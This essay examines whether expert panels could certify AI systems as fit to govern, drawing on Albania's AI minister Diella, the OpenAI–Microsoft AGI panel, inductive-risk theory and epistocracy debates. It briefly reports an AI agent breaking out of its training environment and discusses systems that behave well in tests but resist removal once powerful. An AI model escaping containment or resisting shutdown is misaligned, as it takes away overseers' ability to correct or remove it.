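# Expert scientific panels as certifiers of AI fitness to govern

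## What scientific panels do, and what certifying an AI ruler would add

A scientific panel is a group of specialists whom a government, agency or international organisation asks to examine a technical question and report on it. Such panels review climate research and the trial results of new drugs, and advise the US Congress on subjects from nutrition to nuclear waste. Their members are mostly university researchers and practising professionals who serve for a limited time.

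Some proposals for advanced artificial intelligence (AI) would give a panel of this kind the new task of certifying AI systems. Experts would have to find a system fit or safe before it could hold public authority, or before a company could build one more powerful than the last. A certification is a formal finding by a recognised body that something meets a stated standard, made so that other people can rely on it. For a system that would make binding decisions about people, the standard would be fitness to govern, meaning qualities such as competence, reliability, acceptable aims and acceptance of correction and removal. Even if a panel made this finding carefully and correctly, the AI might still have no right to rule.

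### Assessing, advising, certifying, authorising

Suppose a school needs a bus driver. An optician who measures an applicant's eyesight is assessing evidence. She reports what she finds and how sure she is. A driving instructor who recommends ten more lessons is advising, and the applicant can ignore him. An examiner who passes the applicant is certifying, because the school, the parents and the insurer will all rely on the pass instead of checking the applicant's driving themselves. The school governors who then offer the applicant the job are authorising, because they give a particular person the keys and the right to drive their pupils, and can take both back.

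Thousands of people have passed the same bus-driving test, but passing doesn't entitle any of them to drive a school's bus. The school's governors may well refuse to hire anyone without the certificate, which makes it a condition of the driver's authority. That authority comes from the governors, who are entitled to decide for the school. Most of the confusion about expert panels and AI comes from treating the examiner's certification as if it were the governors' appointment.

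### Three panels at work

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) mostly assesses existing research. The United Nations set it up in 1988 to review the science of climate change, its social and economic impact and the possible responses, and it produced six assessment reports in the next 37 years, according to *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025). Its experts read the research and state what it supports, in working groups on the physical science, on impacts and adaptation, and on cutting emissions. The reports are for governments, which also help to define the questions, review the drafts and approve the summaries for policymakers, while the experts remain responsible for weighing the evidence and writing the reports, according to Oweke's *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Each assessment cycle takes six to seven years. The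 reports have informed the Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement, but Kyoto's emission targets bound states because those states had ratified a treaty.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which medicines may be sold in the United States. When an application is difficult, it can seek advice from a committee of outside physicians, statisticians and other specialists. The committee reads briefing papers from the company and the agency's staff, hears both sides and members of the public at an open meeting, and usually votes on questions the agency has written, such as whether a drug's benefits outweigh its risks. The vote does not bind the agency. The FDA's own approval is much closer to a certificate, since doctors and patients rely on it, and it also authorises the company to sell the drug. Congress gave the agency both powers by statute, but the advisory committee can neither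 certify a drug nor authorise its sale.

The US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine are private institutions that advise the government. Congress chartered the oldest of them in 1863 to investigate scientific subjects whenever a government department asked. When a federal agency or Congress commissions a study, the Academies assemble a committee of volunteers, which works from a written statement of its task. The committee both assesses and advises in a long published report, which contains findings, conclusions and very often recommendations. Outside reviewers read the report in draft. The sponsor, legislators and anyone else concerned can read the final version, but none of them has to follow its recommendations.

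None of these bodies confers anything close to a right to rule. Even the FDA's approval, the strongest verdict in the group, only lets a company offer a product. A patient who distrusts the agency can refuse the drug, but a citizen can't refuse an AI system's decision on a tax bill or benefit claim, so a certificate of fitness to govern would have to justify much more than a drug approval does. Judicial appointments are a closer parallel. In many countries an expert commission vets candidates, and it can have great influence over who becomes a judge. But a constitution or a statute created the office, fixed its powers and set up the commission.

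Scientific panels already assess AI. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, led 96 experts in writing an international report on the safety of advanced AI, published in 2025, and a UN scientific panel on AI first met in March 2026. Bommasani separates three jobs: producing evidence, synthesising it, and forming a scientific consensus. He classes Bengio's report as synthesis. Writing before the UN panel existed, he found that no established body forms consensus on AI policy, and he proposes that NeurIPS, the large annual conference of AI researchers, take on this job. Even a solid consensus would not amount to certification, because it might establish that a type of system carries a serious risk, while a certifier has to decide whether one particular system meets a particular standard.

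### What it could mean for an AI to govern

"Governing" covers a wide range. At the low end, an AI system only recommends. For example, it ranks the bids for a road contract, and an official reads the ranking, signs the award and is accountable for it. Further up, the system decides individual cases and people review its decisions. It awards the contract itself, but a losing bidder can appeal to a human official, and the ministry can overturn the award or switch the system off. At the top, the system holds authority that people cannot easily take back.

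That last position could come about by law, if a constitution barred anyone from overruling the system's decisions, or without any change in the law. A government that had dismissed its procurement staff, lost their knowledge and run every purchase through one system for ten years would keep the legal right to switch it off but might be unable to manage its purchasing without it. Something similar happens at lower levels of government. An official who receives 400 rankings a week and has time to read twenty will sign the rest unread, so a system that was supposed to recommend is then deciding those cases.

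A certificate therefore has to name the position it covers. Evidence that a system ranks bids well while an official checks its work is little guide to how it would behave unchecked, and still less to whether it would accept removal. Certifying an unfit system as fit also does far more harm when the position carries more power. A bad recommender wastes some money until somebody notices, but noticing may not help if the system cannot be removed.

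### Albania's AI minister

Albania's government has already given an AI system the title of minister. On 11 September 2025, Prime Minister Edi Rama announced a cabinet in which Diella, an AI assistant launched that January as a chatbot, was minister for public procurement. Diella was to assess each bid for public contracts independently and objectively, according to Akin Gump's *Albania Appoints First AI-Created Government Minister* (2025), and Rama promised tenders "100% free of corruption". Diella became a minister through political acts alone, without an expert certificate. Rama announced the cabinet, and presidential decrees then appointed him and his ministers. President Bajram Begaj's decree appointing Rama also gave him direct responsibility for Diella, Tirana Times reported.

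Opposition members of parliament shouted and banged their fists when Rama presented the new minister, and the speaker suspended the debate after 25 minutes. Thirty-nine Democratic Party lawmakers then challenged the decrees in the Constitutional Court, arguing that the decrees had set up a new ministerial structure with powers that neither the Constitution nor existing law provided. On 8 October 2026 the court rejected their request by a majority and left the decrees in force, as reported in Albanian Daily News' *Albania’s Constitutional Court Rejects Opposition Bid to Overturn ‘Diella’ Appointment* (2026). It ruled largely on jurisdictional grounds, finding that the decrees were not the kind of general rules it reviews and that the lawmakers were not themselves a party to any conflict between branches of government.

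The opposition lost, but the court's reasoning denied Diella most of what the title of minister had seemed to confer. The court held that the use of a technological tool cannot create, expand, transfer or replace public powers, a limit it drew from the rule of law, according to the text printed in Epoka e Re's *Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e PD-së për ‘ministren virtuale’ Diella* (2026). In its full reasons, which followed on 9 November, the court called Diella an instrument for processing procurement data, with no legal capacity of its own, and neither a constitutional office-holder nor a ministry, according to Zëri's *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026). Two judges dissented and would have struck the provisions down as unconstitutional.

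Because Diella is not legally a person, Albania's rules on who may become a minister and what other posts ministers may hold do not apply to it. Its appointment did not require a technical examination in place of those checks.

Meanwhile, the agency that built Diella came under criminal investigation. Tirana Times' *A Structured Criminal Group Inside a National Security Institution* (2025) reports that anti-corruption prosecutors accused its director and deputy director of working with criminal intermediaries to control tenders. By August 2026 prosecutors had charged both, though there were no indictments yet, and Diella's own development was not among the suspect tenders, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026). The accusations are unproven and don't show how well Diella evaluates bids. But an examiner would also have to consider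 the people who can alter the system, since they could corrupt its decisions if they were dishonest.

It is hard to tell how far Diella has progressed. The government has promised that Diella's decisions will be auditable, but IntelliNews found that details of how it would oversee tenders were still incomplete in the summer of 2026. In November Rama told an audience in Paris that Albania aims to do public procurement entirely with AI, according to 24 Orë's *Inteligjenca Artificiale do të jetë ndryshim loje*. If he means this literally, his goal goes well beyond the data-processing tool that the court described.

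### Thresholds without an examiner

Diella is one system with one narrow job. The larger worry is superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at most intellectual work. As of December 2026, the leading systems carry out long tasks on their own and speed up scientific discovery, and their makers cannot always contain them. In September, an AI agent at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, broke out of its closed training environment, and the company says it then paused work on its strongest models (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). Demands for some form of expert approval have grown as the systems have become more capable. A 2025 public statement, for example, called for a prohibition on superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it could be built safely.

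On 30 November 2026, two of OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, argued in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and a developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each capability threshold. Altman and Brockman suggest perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, as a shared measure. They say that where to set the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do.

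Altman and Brockman do not say to whom a developer must show that its safeguards are adequate. Constantin points out that they also do not say where the first limit should lie or what would happen to a company that ignored it. They were more specific three years earlier. In OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), they and their colleague Ilya Sutskever called for an international authority modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, with power to inspect systems, require audits, test compliance with safety standards and restrict deployment. They also wanted people around the world to decide democratically on the bounds within which AI systems operate, but admitted that they did not yet know how to design a mechanism for this.

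In *People must remain in control of the future*, a short commentary with the same title as the post, the education technologist Stephen Downes (2026) calls the newer version a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is a little unfair to the requirement to show safeguards, which would be a real condition if anyone were responsible for enforcing it, but currently no one is. Perplexity would not solve this problem either, because it may indicate how capable a model is but doesn't measure the model's safeguards or aims.

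The proposal is also about permission to build a system, which differs from permission to govern. A system could pass every threshold and have no claim to any public office. The two questions overlap when a system is far more capable than its overseers, because it might come to hold authority that they could not take back, whether or not anyone had appointed it.

### The parts of a certificate

Suppose Albania had wanted an expert certificate before it made Diella a minister. Someone would have had to write the panel's charge, meaning its question and terms of reference. Asking whether Diella ranks bids accurately is very different from asking whether it can be trusted with all public purchasing. The panel would also have needed standing, the right to have its answer count as settling the matter for Albanians who had never heard of its members. An appointing authority would have had to choose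 members who knew such systems well but didn't depend for their income on the companies that make them.

The members would then have needed evidence, some of it from the agency that built the system, and a way to combine a dozen opinions into one verdict. They would probably have disagreed, so a rule would have been needed on whether to make the disagreement public. The law would have had to specify whether the verdict was legally binding or advisory, in which case Rama could have gone ahead anyway. If a later software update had led Diella to favour one bidder, somebody would have needed the power to withdraw the certificate, and somebody would have had to answer for issuing it.

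## The question the panel is asked

In February 1976 a small outbreak of swine flu at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, killed one soldier. Vaccine advisers to the Centers for Disease Control, the US public health agency, recommended producing a vaccine but not yet giving it to anyone. The agency's director then telephoned the members and asked whether they would oppose a recommendation to immunise every citizen within three months. None did, and President Gerald Ford accepted the plan. By the end of the year 40 million Americans had received the vaccine. The pandemic never came, and the vaccine was associated with a higher risk of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare disease of the nervous system, according to *COVID-19 and the Paradox of Scientific Advice* (2021) by the political scientist Zeynep Pamuk.

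At the meeting the advisers had to work out what the evidence supported, but on the telephone they only had to say whether they objected. An expert who is unsure may well not object. A government that wanted experts to certify Diella could use the same method, asking whether they saw any reason to stop the system and then announcing that they had found it fit.

### A panel to verify AGI

OpenAI and Microsoft once agreed to let experts decide whether OpenAI had built artificial general intelligence (AGI), which loosely means AI as capable as people across most kinds of work. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) describes how the agreement developed. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". When Microsoft invested a year later, OpenAI planned to license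 only pre-AGI technology, so Microsoft's commercial rights would lapse once AGI arrived.

A contract needs a criterion that is easier to check. According to documents reported in December 2024 by The Information, a technology news site, the companies had agreed in 2023 to count AGI as achieved only when OpenAI had systems that could earn the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion.

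In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an "independent expert panel" would verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had reached AGI (OpenAI, 2025). The companies' revenue-sharing agreement would last until the panel verified AGI. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would also end then, or after 2030 if that came first.

OpenAI did not say in the announcement how the contract defined AGI, who would choose the panel, what evidence the members would see, how sure they would have to be or what would happen if they disagreed. The contract may have covered some of this, since the companies said in February 2026 that its definition of AGI and its process were unchanged. But outsiders could not tell what a verdict would mean. The panel would have had nothing to do until OpenAI declared AGI, so one of the two interested parties controlled when the question came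 up.

The two definitions that became public would have given a panel very different work. The charter's wording would have required the panel to decide whether "most" work means most tasks, hours or wages, and whether the AI has to beat an average worker or a very good one. The profit test is much easier to apply, although the panel would still have to forecast whether the AI could earn $100 billion. But the test measures commercial success, and a company could make that much money from a fairly narrow product.

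On 27 April 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft changed their terms again. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft now continue through 2030, up to a cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison takes this to mean that the AGI clause no longer applies.

That September Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described the release of its model GPT-6 Astra as the beginning of "the AGI era". He said people might look back and say that AGI was created at about this time, perhaps with this model (quoted in Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*). Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived. Neither had a panel's verdict, and AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither specified a definition, test or threshold.

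Test scores would not have settled the question for a panel. On ARC-AGI-3, which tests whether a system can work out the rules of unfamiliar environments, Astra scored 62.7% with the standard set-up and 99.9% with an adapter that preserved its reasoning between requests. Someone would have had to decide which set-up counted. Even then, the test's makers warn that a near-perfect score does not prove AGI, and AGI Society notes that researchers have no generally accepted test for it.

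### The parts of fitness

Fitness to govern is at least as vague as AGI, and experts can settle some parts of it much better than others.

Competence at a named task is the easiest to measure. If an AI ranks bids for road contracts, a panel can give it 500 old tenders and compare its rankings with those of experienced procurement officers. Most of this is a matter of fact, but someone has to decide what a good ranking is. If the second-cheapest bidder would hire local workers and the cheapest would not, the better bid depends on what the government wants from its roads budget, which the panel can't learn by testing the AI.

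Reliability is measured by a failure rate, which anyone can check once people agree on what to count. A system that gets 2% of cases wrong overall might get 1% wrong for nine-tenths of the public and 11% wrong for the remaining tenth, perhaps people who write in a second language. A panel can report all three figures, but whether 2% is good enough and whether 11% for a minority rules the system out are questions about fairness.

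Whether a system accepts correction and removal is also mostly a factual question. It is difficult to answer because a system that behaves well in a test may not do so once it has real power. Whose corrections the system should accept is a value judgement. A procurement system that obeys every order from the minister will also obey an order to favour the minister's cousin. A system that refuses unlawful orders must rely on its own reading of the law, and is harder to correct when that reading is wrong. A legislature has to choose between these designs before a panel can check whether the system follows the chosen one.

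Experts have the least special authority over whether a system's aims are good. They may be able to discover that it gives up some accuracy to clear cases faster, but the people whose cases it decides are just as entitled to say whether that is acceptable. The word "acceptable" makes this easy to miss. Pamuk discusses what philosophers call thick concepts, words such as "harm" and "damage" that both describe a thing and judge it. Anyone who accepts a panel's finding of "acceptable aims" as a technical result also accepts the panel's moral judgement.

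### How sure the panel has to be

The panel has to make a value judgement even when the question is purely factual. Rudner (1953) gave the classic argument for this in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how serious a mistake would be. A scientist should be very confident before accepting that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of poison, but can be much less confident before accepting that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Rudner wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's scientists had wanted to be that the first atomic bomb would not set off an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether any of them had consciously asked that question.

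The philosopher Carl Hempel later named this problem inductive risk, meaning the risk of error in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. He listed four possible outcomes, which also apply to a certifying panel. The panel is right if it certifies a fit system or refuses an unfit one. Certifying an unfit system is a false certification, and refusing a fit one is a wrongful refusal.

Hempel had considered only the final decision to accept or reject a hypothesis. Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, showed that researchers take similar risks much earlier in their research. Her examples come from animal studies of dioxins, a group of chemicals suspected of causing cancer. Researchers compare cancer rates in exposed and unexposed animals and have to choose how large a difference will count as significant. A stricter standard gives fewer false alarms but misses more real dangers.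 Reducing both errors at once requires a better experiment, such as one with more animals.

Researchers also have to decide whether a doubtful observation counts as sound data, and the people who use the results may never hear about that choice. An examiner testing an AI system might have to decide whether a shutdown that took forty seconds too long was a technical fault or an attempt to resist. A cautious examiner and a relaxed one could report different failure rates from the same logs.

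The natural reply is that scientists don't have to accept or reject hypotheses. They can report how probable a hypothesis is and let whoever has to act decide whether that is enough. Jeffrey argued this in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956). A doctor can inoculate a child against polio without accepting as certain that the vaccine is safe, because she only needs enough confidence to go ahead with that child. A vet treating a monkey might need less, so a laboratory can't decide for both of them by "accepting" that the vaccine is safe.

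Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 0.95 has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 0.95, and that accepting it also requires a value judgement. This answer is clever but not very strong, because a small error in a reported probability usually does much less harm than a wrong yes or no. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees with critics that Rudner's argument is flawed, but defends his conclusion for scientists who advise governments. She argues that, for practical reasons, they can't avoid value judgements when they communicate their results.

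Gregor Betz, a more recent defender of value-free science, recommends that advisers hedge, weakening a claim until the evidence puts it beyond reasonable doubt, and he offers the IPCC as an example. In *The example of the IPCC does not vindicate the Value Free Ideal*, Stephen John replies that the IPCC still has to "translate" its claims and that the argument from inductive risk applies to its work.

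A hedged answer cannot serve as a certificate, because a certificate has to be a yes or a no. A panel could weaken "fit to govern" to "passed these tests on these dates", which would be true but would not help anyone decide whether to give the system power. Jeffrey's division of labour is more promising. The panel can report a probability if somebody else has already decided how high it has to be.

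### Deriving the threshold

The required probability depends on the costs of the two mistakes. Let p be the probability that the system is fit, F the cost of false certification and R the cost of wrongful refusal, with both costs measured against the correct verdict. If the panel certifies, it makes a mistake with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p)F. If it refuses, it makes a mistake with probability p, and the expected cost is pR. Certifying is the better choice when

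(1 − p)F < pR

Adding pF to both sides gives F < p(F + R), and dividing by F + R gives the rule:

certify only if p > F / (F + R)

The threshold depends only on the ratio of the harm from false certification to the harm from wrongful refusal. If false certification is nine times as bad as wrongful refusal, the threshold is 0.90. If it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 0.99.

Two experts can read the same evidence, agree that the probability of fitness is 0.95, and still vote differently. The first considers a wrongful certification 9 times as harmful as a wrongful refusal. Counting a wrongful refusal as one unit of harm, she expects 0.05 × 9 = 0.45 units from certifying and 0.95 from refusing, so she votes to certify. The second considers a wrongful certification 99 times as harmful. He expects 0.05 × 99 = 4.95 units from certifying and the same 0.95 from refusing, so he votes no. They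 would still disagree if further tests raised their shared estimate to 0.98. A minister who saw the split would probably conclude that the science was unsettled, even though the two experts agree on the science.

The right ratio depends on how much power the system will have. In the OpenAI–Microsoft case, a wrong verdict in either direction would mostly have moved money from one company to the other, so the two errors would have been about equally bad and a threshold near 0.5 would have been defensible. That threshold would be reckless for an AI that nobody could remove, because the harm from false certification has no obvious upper limit. Even if the panel treated false certification as only 999 times as bad as wrongful refusal, it would need a probability of 0.999 to certify. But wrongful refusal also harms people, such as those who wait a year for a decision that a good system could have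 made in a week.

The formula simplifies the decision by adding up losses that fall on different people and leaving out options such as a six-month trial, which might be better than either verdict. If the members can say only that p lies somewhere between 0.85 and 0.97, they can't determine whether it meets a threshold of 0.90. Publishing the threshold also tempts an expert who wants the system approved, but privately puts the probability at 0.88, to report 0.91.

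### Neutral or useful

The panel could choose the cost ratio itself, since its members probably understand the dangers best. Pamuk explains why this would be a problem for them. People expect a scientific committee to be neutral about moral and political values and also useful to the government, and she calls the conflict between these expectations the paradox of scientific advice. To be useful, a committee has to judge whether the evidence is sufficient for some purpose, select the findings that matter and say whether they are good or bad news. Each step involves values, yet much of the committee's authority comes from the belief that it has not taken sides. If it makes only neutral statements, it is less useful to the government.

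British advisers ran into this problem early in the COVID-19 pandemic. The government's modellers predicted between 250,000 and 500,000 deaths, but its main scientific advisory body recommended no strict measures until late March 2020. The public took this advice to be scientific, but it depended partly on a political forecast. Members later said in interviews that they had not seriously considered a lockdown, partly because they believed extreme measures would be politically unacceptable.

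A committee can also decline to answer the question. In 1801 the French government asked a group of engineers to choose between two tunnel projects for the Saint-Quentin Canal. The engineers decided they were not qualified to make the final choice and sent back conflicting majority and minority opinions, which enraged Napoleon, according to *Judging the Science* in Issues in Science and Technology.

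Pamuk finds both of the usual solutions unsatisfactory. The hedging that Betz recommends may lead a committee to leave out an unlikely but disastrous outcome. For example, a panel might not report a 2% chance that an AI would resist removal because it thinks the evidence is too weak. If wrongly certifying an AI is 99 times as bad as wrongly refusing one, that 2% chance would be reason enough to refuse the certificate.

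In later work, Douglas wants scientists to take moral responsibility for such judgements, preferably by using the public's values. For example, they should emphasise the danger of an air pollutant that may be causing deaths. Pamuk answers that this example is persuasive because most people already accept caution in environmental policy. Where no such agreement exists, scientists have to guess what the public wants or fall back on their own values. Scientists certifying an AI to govern would be in that position, because no public has yet decided how many wrongful refusals it would accept to avoid one false certification.

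Pamuk proposes opening the committee's assumptions to public debate, partly through published minority reports. Carrier (2021), in *What Does Good Science-Based Advice to Politics Look Like?*, suggests an approach that is easier to write into a panel's charge. Under it, society makes the value choices, and the advisers treat them as stated premises without having to endorse them. The advisers can also work out separate policy packages for different goals. A certifying panel could report that a system passes at 9 to 1 and fails at 99 to 1, and the legislature would then have to say openly which ratio it wants.

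### A court for facts alone

In 1967, the American physicist Arthur Kantrowitz proposed an institution based on separating facts from values. Journalists later named it the science court. As Jurs (2010) describes the plan in *Science Court*, someone would first separate the scientific questions in a policy dispute from the moral and political ones. Scientists for each side would argue about the scientific questions and, in a later version, cross-examine each other. Expert judges who had not taken part in the dispute would then publish their findings. They might rule on how many cancers a given dose of radiation causes, but not on how many a society should accept in return for electricity.

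The idea was nearly tested. President Ford's administration set up a task force in 1976, chaired by Kantrowitz, and by January 1977 the leaders of 28 scientific organisations had endorsed an experiment. The White House lost interest after Jimmy Carter became president. Minnesota's governor tried to use the procedure in a dispute over a high-voltage power line, but the two sides never agreed to it and no court was held.

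Critics doubted from the start that separating facts from values would work. Earl Callen argued that facts can't be separated from other issues so easily. Barry Casper objected that somebody has to choose which questions the court will hear, and that this choice usually depends on political and value judgements. A US government review made much the same point in 1993 when it dismissed the idea of a science court. Kantrowitz (1995), in *The Separation of Facts and Values*, replied that people can separate the two better if they try. Pamuk sides with the critics in Undark's *Zeynep Pamuk on the Case for Creating Science Courts*, because she thinks scientists can't debate the science without considering how people will use it. Her own version of the court would have a jury of citizens.

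Allan Mazur, a sociologist on the task force, later became more optimistic after seeing small-scale trials of the method. In *The Science Court*, Mazur (1993) reports that separating factual questions from policy was never a serious problem in these trials. Nobody could resolve the few remaining factual disputes with the available data, and he concluded that the court could do without judges.

Mazur refereed one trial himself, in a dispute over power lines in New York State, which *Separating Disputes over Facts from Disputes over Values* (Mazur, Marino and Becker, 1981) describes. Andrew Marino and Robert Becker, technical critics of the lines, first claimed that no likely biological effect of the lines could be shown to be harmless. Nobody could refute this, because nobody can prove that anything, even apple juice, is free of every conceivable kind of harm. After Mazur passed on their opponents'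 criticisms, the two men rewrote their claims to say that people exposed to a particular type of line for as little as five years would differ from other people in things such as growth, blood pressure and reaction time. Two of the opposing experts found this specific enough to disagree with, though another still thought it almost impossible to judge.

Mazur's experience is a better answer to Callen than to Casper. It suggests that hostile experts can agree on a testable question once someone has chosen the topic. In New York the topic was health, but opponents of the lines also objected that utility companies were using legal powers to make farmers sell rights over their land. A science court could have found the lines safe without addressing that complaint.

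### A charge for benefit appeals

A charge for an AI panel could be worded like Mazur's and take its values from a legislature, as Carrier suggests. The panel might, for example, assess an AI that would decide appeals from people refused disability benefit. Claimants who lost could still go to a human tribunal, and the benefits agency could switch the system off the same day. Parliament might give the panel the following charge, with illustrative numbers.

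1. Consider version 3 of the system for one job, deciding written appeals about disability benefit, with a further appeal to a human tribunal. Do not consider whether an AI ought to have this job. Parliament will decide that.
2. Test the system on 2,000 past appeals that its developer has never seen. Three experienced tribunal judges will decide each appeal independently, and the majority's answer will count as correct. The system may wrongly refuse benefit in at most 3% of the appeals and wrongly grant it in at most 6%.
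3. Report wrongful refusals of benefit separately for claimants with a mental illness, claimants writing in a second language and claimants without a representative. The rate may not exceed 5% for any of these groups.
4. Overturn 200 of the system's decisions and check whether it follows each ruling in later cases of the same kind. It must do so in at least 99% of them. Also suspend it without warning 50 times. It fails if it resists or evades a suspension even once.
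5. Check whether its decisions change with anything that the law tells officials to ignore, such as the cost of a claim to the agency. They must not.
6. State the probability that the system will stay within all these limits during its first year of use. Parliament considers false certification nine times as bad as wrongful refusal, so certify only if the probability is above 0.90. If you cannot judge whether it is, refuse.
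7. List every value judgement that you had to make because this charge did not settle it.

The lower limit for wrongful refusals of benefit reflects a judgement that leaving a sick person without income does more harm than overpaying. The fifth item replaces "acceptable aims" with the much narrower question of whether the system obeys benefits law, so the system could pass with aims that nobody had examined. That may be tolerable when claimants can appeal to a human and the system can be switched off, but it would not be if nobody could remove the system.

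The sixth item requires one probability because confidence in the separate parts can be misleading. A panel might be 95% sure that the system meets each of the four parts of the standard: competence, failure rates, correction and aims. If those doubts are independent, the panel is only about 81% sure that the system meets all four (0.95⁴ ≈ 0.81). It should then refuse the certificate, even though each part alone would clear the 0.90 threshold.

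The last item will not catch everything, because scientists do not always recognise their own value judgements, as Pamuk warns. Parliament might also be reluctant to fill in the numbers, since few politicians want to say publicly what share of sick people a machine may wrongly turn down. The panel would then have to choose the limits itself or send the charge back, as the French engineers did.

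## Expertise, democratic mandate and the charge of technocracy

Suppose Parliament did fill in the numbers for its benefit appeals, the panel stayed within its remit, and the system passed every test. Many people would then say the system should get the job. If it makes fewer mistakes than the officials who decide appeals now, keeping the officials means more sick people wrongly lose their income. The same reasoning applies to bigger jobs, and it would ultimately justify handing the whole government to whichever system governs best.

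Critics would call this technocracy, meaning that technical experts decide matters that belong to citizens or their representatives. A related term in philosophy is epistocracy, or rule by those who know best. Plato wanted philosophers to rule, and in the nineteenth century John Stuart Mill proposed extra votes for the better educated. Most of the arguments for and against giving such people more power also apply to a machine.

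### From knowing best to ruling

The case for letting the best-informed system rule has three premises and a conclusion.

1. Some political decisions are better than others, whatever anyone thinks of them.
2. The AI system knows better than the citizens do which decisions those are.
3. Whoever knows better should have authority over those who know less.
4. The AI system should therefore have authority over the citizens.

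The conclusion follows if the premises are true, but a panel's certificate is evidence only that the system knows better. No number of tests can show whether knowledge gives anyone a right to command.

The philosopher David Estlund accepts that some political decisions are better than others and that some people are better at recognising them. In Estlund (2009), *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, he argues against inferring authority from knowledge, which he calls the expert/boss fallacy. His reply to anyone who makes this inference is "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A doctor knows far more than her patient, but her right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent. Most citizens never consented to their government, so its authority must have some other source.

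Knowledge is a poor basis for political authority. If knowing best entitled people to rule, and one religion were true, its followers could rule everyone else on many political questions, including people who sincerely doubt that the religion is true. Estlund used Catholics as his example in a debate with the economist Bryan Caplan on Cato Unbound, then argued that the case for rule by economists was no better.

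He concludes that a claim to expertise can justify authority only if all "qualified" points of view could accept it. He doesn't require unanimity, because that would give a veto to people who think their own race should rule the others. A mistaken view can still qualify, as long as it isn't crazy or vicious. Even if an atheist is wrong about God, for example, it is wrong to force him to obey a law whose only justification is Catholic doctrine.

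Estlund suspects that no ranking of citizens by political wisdom would pass this test. One reason is the demographic objection: highly educated people may share other traits that harm their judgement more than education improves it. Researchers can correct for race, class, gender and religion, as Caplan did, but a reasonable person could still suspect that a trait nobody has thought to measure is harming the educated group's judgement. Landa and Pevnick (2019) attribute the standard view that epistocracy is unjustifiable to this objection and to reasonable disagreement about who knows best.

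An AI system seems to avoid part of this problem, because putting a machine above everybody doesn't rank some citizens above others. But suspicion of unmeasured traits is at least as reasonable when a few companies have trained the system by methods they only partly understand. A citizen could reasonably worry, for example, that it favours its developer in a way no test has found.

Estlund thinks democracy can pass his test without being the best way to find good policies. He compares it to a jury trial, where a jailer must not free a prisoner he believes is innocent, because trials tend to reach the right verdict and all qualified points of view can recognise that. Fairness is not enough, since a coin toss is also fair. He argues that democracy does better than chance, and finds good decisions more often than any other procedure that all qualified views could accept. Parliament could therefore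 have more right than an AI to make laws, even if the AI would write better ones.

Most people never agreed to the jury system, but Estlund thinks that refusing would have been wrong, and that this binds them as if they had agreed. A supporter of AI rule might argue that it would also be wrong to refuse a system that would save thousands of lives. But the jury's authority depends on a tendency to be right that all qualified people can see. Few people could see this for themselves in an AI system, so they would have to rely on the panel's judgment.

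### Objections to the acceptability test

In the same Cato Unbound debate, Caplan replied that "because I know best" is a much better answer than "because there are more of us". He also thought Estlund's test was close to circular, since democracy wins by definition if popularity decides which views are reasonable. If the standard is something other than popularity, Caplan objected that the average American's economic views are at least moderately crazy, and he asked how wrong a majority could be before it lost its claim to rule.

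The test depends heavily on who counts as qualified, and Estlund admits that this needs more work. Viehoff (2016), in *Authority and Expertise*, cites Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen among the critics who doubt that the test rules out every form of epistocracy. In a country where almost everyone was a Nazi, for example, almost nobody's objections would count, and the few decent people left could claim the right to rule because they knew better. That case is extreme, but a government that wanted an AI ruler would have a strong motive to classify people who distrust AI as unreasonable.

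Mulligan, in *On the Compatibility of Epistocracy and Public Reason*, argues that Estlund's demographic objection would rule out too many forms of government. He proposes a "viability constraint", under which an objection to one form of government fails if it would also defeat every other plausible form. He then applies Estlund's objection to democracy, starting from Condorcet's jury theorem. If voters choose independently between two options and each is more likely than not to be right, a majority becomes almost certain to be right as the electorate grows. By Mulligan's calculation, the majority in an electorate of more than 2,633 voters, each right 52% of the time, is more likely to be right than a despot who is right 98% of the time.

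However, voters may share biases that cancel out this advantage. Caplan's surveys suggest that ordinary Americans underestimate the benefits of markets and dealing with foreigners. Mulligan argues that if a reasonable suspicion of bias rules out government by the educated, it also rules out government by the majority.

Estlund argues that unequal voting needs more justification than equal voting, because it formally and permanently subjects some people to others. Mulligan answers that citizens already live under officials they didn't elect, and that if all coercion needs justifying, the default should be no government. This reply is fair when the alternative is Mill's extra votes, since everyone would still have a vote, but much weaker when the alternative is an AI that nobody can remove. People who lose to a biased majority can try again at the next election, but under such an AI there might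 be no later election that could change who governs.

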